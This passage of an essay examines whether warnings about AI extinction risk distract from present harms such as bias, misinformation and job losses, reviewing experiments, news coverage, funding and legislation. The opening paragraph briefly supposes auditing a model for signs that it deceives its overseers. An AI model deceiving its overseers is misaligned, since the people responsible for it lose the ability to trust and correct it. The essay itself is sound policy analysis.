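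Shared measures still leave a dispute about priorities. If a law funds 100 hours of auditing for each new model, somebody has to decide how many hours go to checking for wrong voting information and how many to looking for signs that the model deceives its overseers. A model could pass every test of the first kind and fail the second. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. When they do, the original disagreement returns on a smaller scale, over how to divide an existing budget.

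Attention to present harms can also distract from future ones. Gavin Newsom, the Californian governor, vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk partly because it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialized ones that might be just as disruptive. He also said that it could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. So talk of other risks helped to defeat a regulation that companies disliked, the same effect *Nature* blames on doomsday talk. A company can also win praise for fixing an embarrassing fault, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, without anyone asking about its plans for much more powerful systems. These examples don't make present harms less important, but they show that a company's preference for discussing one subject over the other isn't enough to tell which is the distraction.

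### What is owed to the victims

None of these replies answers the moral claim. The Dutch tax administration would have owed its victims their money back whether or not anyone had heard of superintelligence, and however much public attention AI received. Even if that attention grows, people still have to decide how to use their time.

A person who puts such debts first can accept every estimate of the expected loss from superintelligence and still reject premise 4, that people should rank questions by the expected value at stake in them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) make a related point in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, that someone who believes we should help the worst-off members of society first will probably work on AI and social justice, whatever they think about extreme but uncertain risks.

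The appeal to identifiable victims is less reliable. Nobody can name the people who missed an election because of a chatbot, or those a call center would have hired in 2026 if chatbots didn't exist. The possible victims of superintelligence also include real, identifiable people. In the earlier invented example, each of the 8 billion people now alive faces a 2.5% risk of being killed, and hardly any of them agreed to it. Price and Connelly mention the legal charge of reckless endangerment, which punishes people for exposing others to danger even if nobody gets hurt. If companies owe something to the people they have injured, they also owe something to the people they are putting at risk.

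The moral claim is therefore strongest as a claim about responsibility. A government that has wrongly impoverished families, or a company whose chatbot misinforms voters, can't excuse itself by pointing to a larger problem elsewhere. The claim is weaker as advice to a student or donor who has harmed nobody and is free to choose a cause. It is also a much stronger objection to the astronomical version of Yudkowsky's argument than to the ordinary one, because the 10¹⁶ people who might live later can't be identified and haven't been wronged.

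### Attempts to dissolve the division

Several researchers have argued against the current division between the two camps. Seth Baum, who called them "presentists" and "futurists", suggested in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the more useful division was between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Gebru and Yudkowsky would both belong to the second group.

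Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people who work on current AI problems and people who work on advanced AI have selfish reasons to read each other's work. The research directions, policies and collaborations chosen now for problems like privacy could strongly affect what happens with advanced AI. People who work on current problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

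Prunkl and Whittlestone object to the labels themselves, because "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it cover effects of every size or only the very largest?

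How advanced a capability is and how far off its effects are can each vary by degree, and one doesn't determine the other. Today's AI systems use so much data that they could permanently change what people expect to keep private, which would be a distant effect of a current capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect such cases, along with whatever may happen over the next five to ten years, because they fit neither the near-term nor the long-term camp. They also use Etzioni's dispute with Bostrom to show how these labels can obscure a disagreement. Etzioni argued about when superintelligence would arrive, but the two disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk at the time.

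These distinctions help people find out what they disagree about, but they don't resolve the disagreement, and Prunkl and Whittlestone don't say they do. Two people who agree on all four answers for a project may still disagree about whether to fund it if one thinks living people have a stronger claim than future people.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose a way for the two camps to cooperate despite their disagreement. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people who disagree on principles support the same policy for their own reasons, as the countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. They recommend this when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They suggest four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, the protection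 of public debate from disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities shape what people think. Such limits address one camp's worry about surveillance and manipulation now, as well as the other's worry that a future government could use the same tools to lock in its values forever.

Stix and Maas support their proposal with three historical cases. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas think, lost a chance to influence policy. Three selected cases can't show that unity made the difference, particularly for a treaty between two superpowers that had other reasons to sign. But officials plausibly listen less to experts who attack each other at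 hearings.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement has drawbacks. It may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And if the parties agree only that developers should be "responsible", nobody could enforce the agreement.

The safety and ethics camps have not merged. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how far they engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, 72 papers as politely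 coexisting, 59 as bridging the fields and 32 as openly hostile. Ethics papers were more often hostile, and safety papers more often bridged the fields.

A paper on bias in mortgage lending has no particular reason to mention superintelligence, so the 95.4% figure is a poor measure of hostility between the fields. The 32 hostile papers are under 1% of the total, which suggests that the dispute is much more prominent in newspapers than in research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working on problems that both fields already study, such as transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They leave open whether anyone could or should reconcile the two sides' values, and they see some merit in keeping the communities separate, since forcing them together could weaken what each does well.

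## Evidence on whether the distraction happens

In 2023, hardly anyone who argued about the distraction had data, but researchers have since collected some on parts of the question. Swoboda and colleagues concede a limited distraction, which could affect some groups and not others. For example, newspaper readers might worry about both dangers while a foundation or a parliament attends to only one.

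### Public opinion

The most direct test comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

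Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ between groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If warnings about extinction distract readers, people who have just read them should rate the immediate risks lower than the control group does. The table shows how much higher or lower their ratings were.

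| What participants rated about immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
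| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would put three or four results below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of them is statistically significant. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which is what the critics would predict and narrowly misses statistical significance. The third experiment, run partly to check this result, was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. It found a small rise. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among Americans like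 those in the sample. But the experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

Reading headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophes, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They still considered immediate harms more likely. In all groups, participants gave existential and immediate risks about the same rating for impact, which is strange because an existential catastrophe could kill everyone. Perhaps the impact scale, which stops at 10, is too short to show the difference.

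The study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the trade-offs that critics have in mind. Participants could rate two problems as equally serious without having to divide limited time between them, as a committee must. They also answered shortly after reading five headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes's summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

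### Which warnings would move people to act

Many people who are worried about AI do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Respondents therefore had to choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales didn't require.

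Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and ranked only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24.

If warnings about extinction are this unpersuasive, they probably aren't drawing many ordinary voters away from campaigns about jobs or children. But nobody in the test signed anything, and it only ranks messages against each other, so even the weakest might have persuaded some people. There were also only three messages per theme, so a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, considerably lowered the average for mental health.

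Trippenbach and colleagues want rules against catastrophic risks, and conclude that campaigners should start with harms that people already recognise. A scandal about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against more extreme dangers. Attention to present harms would then serve the campaign against extinction, which is nearly the opposite of what the critics fear. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this might not work. Legislators could pass an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more.

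### News coverage and searches

The critics' complaint is partly about newspapers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 that reported negative effects of AI and used a language model to sort these effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

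| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

On these figures, societal risks got seven times as much coverage as existential ones. Mittelstadt and Wachter's worry that environmental damage is neglected looks better founded, but coverage of extinction can hardly have caused that neglect if it took up only 7% of the articles.

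The exact shares are less certain than the decimals suggest. When the researchers checked a sample of 1,060 effects against their own labels, they found that the model had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they were looking for, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages. The shares also depend on how the categories are drawn. A second count, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), put about 20% of American articles on AI's harms under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes both the end of humanity, which right-wing outlets emphasised, and chatbots with easily broken safeguards, which left-wing outlets emphasised.

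Neither count can show whether displacement happened, because each is a total for nearly three years of coverage. Detecting it would require knowing whether articles on discrimination became rarer when articles on extinction became more common. The counts also give a front-page story the same weight as a short item that few people read.

Google searches give a rough comparison of interest over time. Searches for existential risk jumped in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction. Compared with the months just before, searches for AI ethics then rose by 1 standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), those for algorithmic bias by 0.5 and those for copyright by 1.3, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

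These rises don't show that talk of extinction helped, because ChatGPT was making people curious about everything to do with AI at the time. A simple regression that allows for general interest in AI gives mixed results. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk goes with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright, but with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. For most of the other topics and people, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Other news could have caused any of these changes.

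Later search data suggest that present harms can get attention on their own. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had been confiding in a chatbot.

### Money

Spending on catastrophic risks has grown very fast. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security and to training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

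Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, although many are best guesses and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

On the other side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced a joint programme in October 2025 that prioritises democracy, education, culture, work and security. They committed $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year on average (the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The shared fund made its first grants in May 2026. These were small, with $8 million going to organisations and another $10 million set aside for a later open call (Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). The foundations also make related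 grants of their own, such as $2 million to AI Now, which objects to doomsday talk, for its work on national security and AI (the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*).

The $1.85 billion for catastrophic risks is more than 18 times the $100 million for present harms, but the two figures measure different things. The first is a forecast for a single year, and the second is an average over a five-year pledge. Humanity AI supports the arts and education as well as the victims of faulty systems. Manifund's total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers AI's effects on young people, which is a present harm by most definitions. Both figures also leave out most of the work, because foundations don't fund the consumer agencies, courts and unions that deal with present harms, or the safety researchers that companies and governments employ.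 Philanthropists probably give several times as much to reduce catastrophic risks as to reduce present harms, but nobody has good figures for society as a whole.

A large gap is evidence of distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. None of the ten foundations appears on Manifund's list, so the two causes draw mostly on different donors. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If its AI budget is taking money from anything else, it is most likely taking it from those other causes.

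Funding for present harms also grew after 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, which is almost four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for similar work, less than half the later pledge. These totals can't rule out that funding would have grown even faster if nobody had been talking about extinction.

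The two causes may compete more for people than for money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can find and assess projects. It says a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important, but if the post is roughly right, AI safety organisations will be able to outbid smaller groups for the same lawyers and researchers, which a comparison of grants wouldn't show.

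### Laws

Several lawmakers who acted on extreme risks also acted on present harms, which suggests that attending to one kind of risk does not require neglecting the other.

| Who acted | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | An executive order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests | The same order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses |
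| European Union, 2024 | The AI Act makes developers of the largest general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks | The same act bans social scoring and regulates AI in hiring and lending |
| California, autumn 2025 | SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents | SB 243 makes companion chatbots follow a procedure when users mention suicide, and remind children to take breaks |
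| New York, 2025 | The RAISE Act sets similar rules for large developers | A separate law regulates companion chatbots |
| US Congress, 2025 | No comparable law | The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones |

Congress is the clearest counterexample to the claim that politicians concentrate on future AI. Two years after the extinction statement, it passed a law against deepfake pornography, one of the harms that Hanna and Bender had said talk of extinction was obscuring. When President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, he removed its rules on both current harms and future risks, which suggests that the two causes can be set back together.

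In 2023, Arvind Narayanan, Lazar and Howard argued that present risks should come first. Narayanan has since said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks events have borne out neither a distracting effect on individual opinions nor one on the coalitions that influence policy. His main example is the executive order, where he says the safety and ethics camps benefited from each other although they were mostly unwilling to work together. This is one person's judgement, but he gave up a position he had defended in public.

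Lists of paired laws can leave out relevant vetoes, however. In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots and another that would have limited employers' use of automated decisions. Two weeks earlier he had signed the law on frontier models. These decisions could be read as an example of distraction, but Newsom seems to prefer modest AI laws, whether they address current harms or catastrophic risk. He objected that the two bills were too broad, and he had also vetoed the earlier bill on catastrophic risk.

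The European record is also mixed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, by up to 16 months, while the rules for the largest models stayed in force. A delay hurts people whom those systems treat unfairly. But the Commission said the technical standards weren't ready, and companies had been lobbying for a delay, so fear of superintelligence is not an obvious cause.

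The best example of displacement is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were a better place to address present harms. But a legislature can add hearings more easily than a two-day summit can add sessions.

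None of this shows what would have happened otherwise. California might have passed a tougher chatbot law if its legislators had never heard warnings that AI could cause extinction, or no law at all if years of argument about advanced AI had not made them familiar with the technology. The suicides of several teenagers probably contributed more to the passage of SB 243 than either camp did. A law's existence is also weak evidence of how many officials will enforce it.

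### A study that would settle more

A better test would involve people who control an agenda. Researchers could offer a free briefing to one committee in each of the 99 US state legislative chambers, randomly assigning each briefing to cover either extinction risk from AI or something unrelated, such as water supply. Over the next two years, they would count each chamber's hearings and bills on advanced AI, on present harms from AI, and on everything else.

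A test of whether the distraction happens has to count hearings on every subject, including those unrelated to AI. The critics would be right if chambers that heard about extinction held fewer hearings on biased algorithms. But those chambers might instead hold more hearings on both kinds of AI risk and fewer on roads, in which case superintelligence would draw attention away from other subjects but not from the victims of biased algorithms.

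Because legislators talk to each other, researchers would have to randomize whole chambers rather than individual members. With about 50 chambers in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation, so researchers would need to repeat it in other countries' regional parliaments to detect smaller ones. One briefing is also much weaker than years of lobbying.

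Foundations could gather evidence more cheaply by having staff write down, before each AI safety grant, what they would otherwise fund. After a few hundred grants, they could estimate how often the alternative was work on present harms. The argument that AI safety takes money from that work currently lacks such an estimate.

Company lobbying is harder to study because no firm will let researchers randomly assign what it tells a minister. Researchers could instead use lobbying records to check whether firms whose executives warn of extinction oppose bills on present harms more often than similar firms whose executives don't give such warnings.
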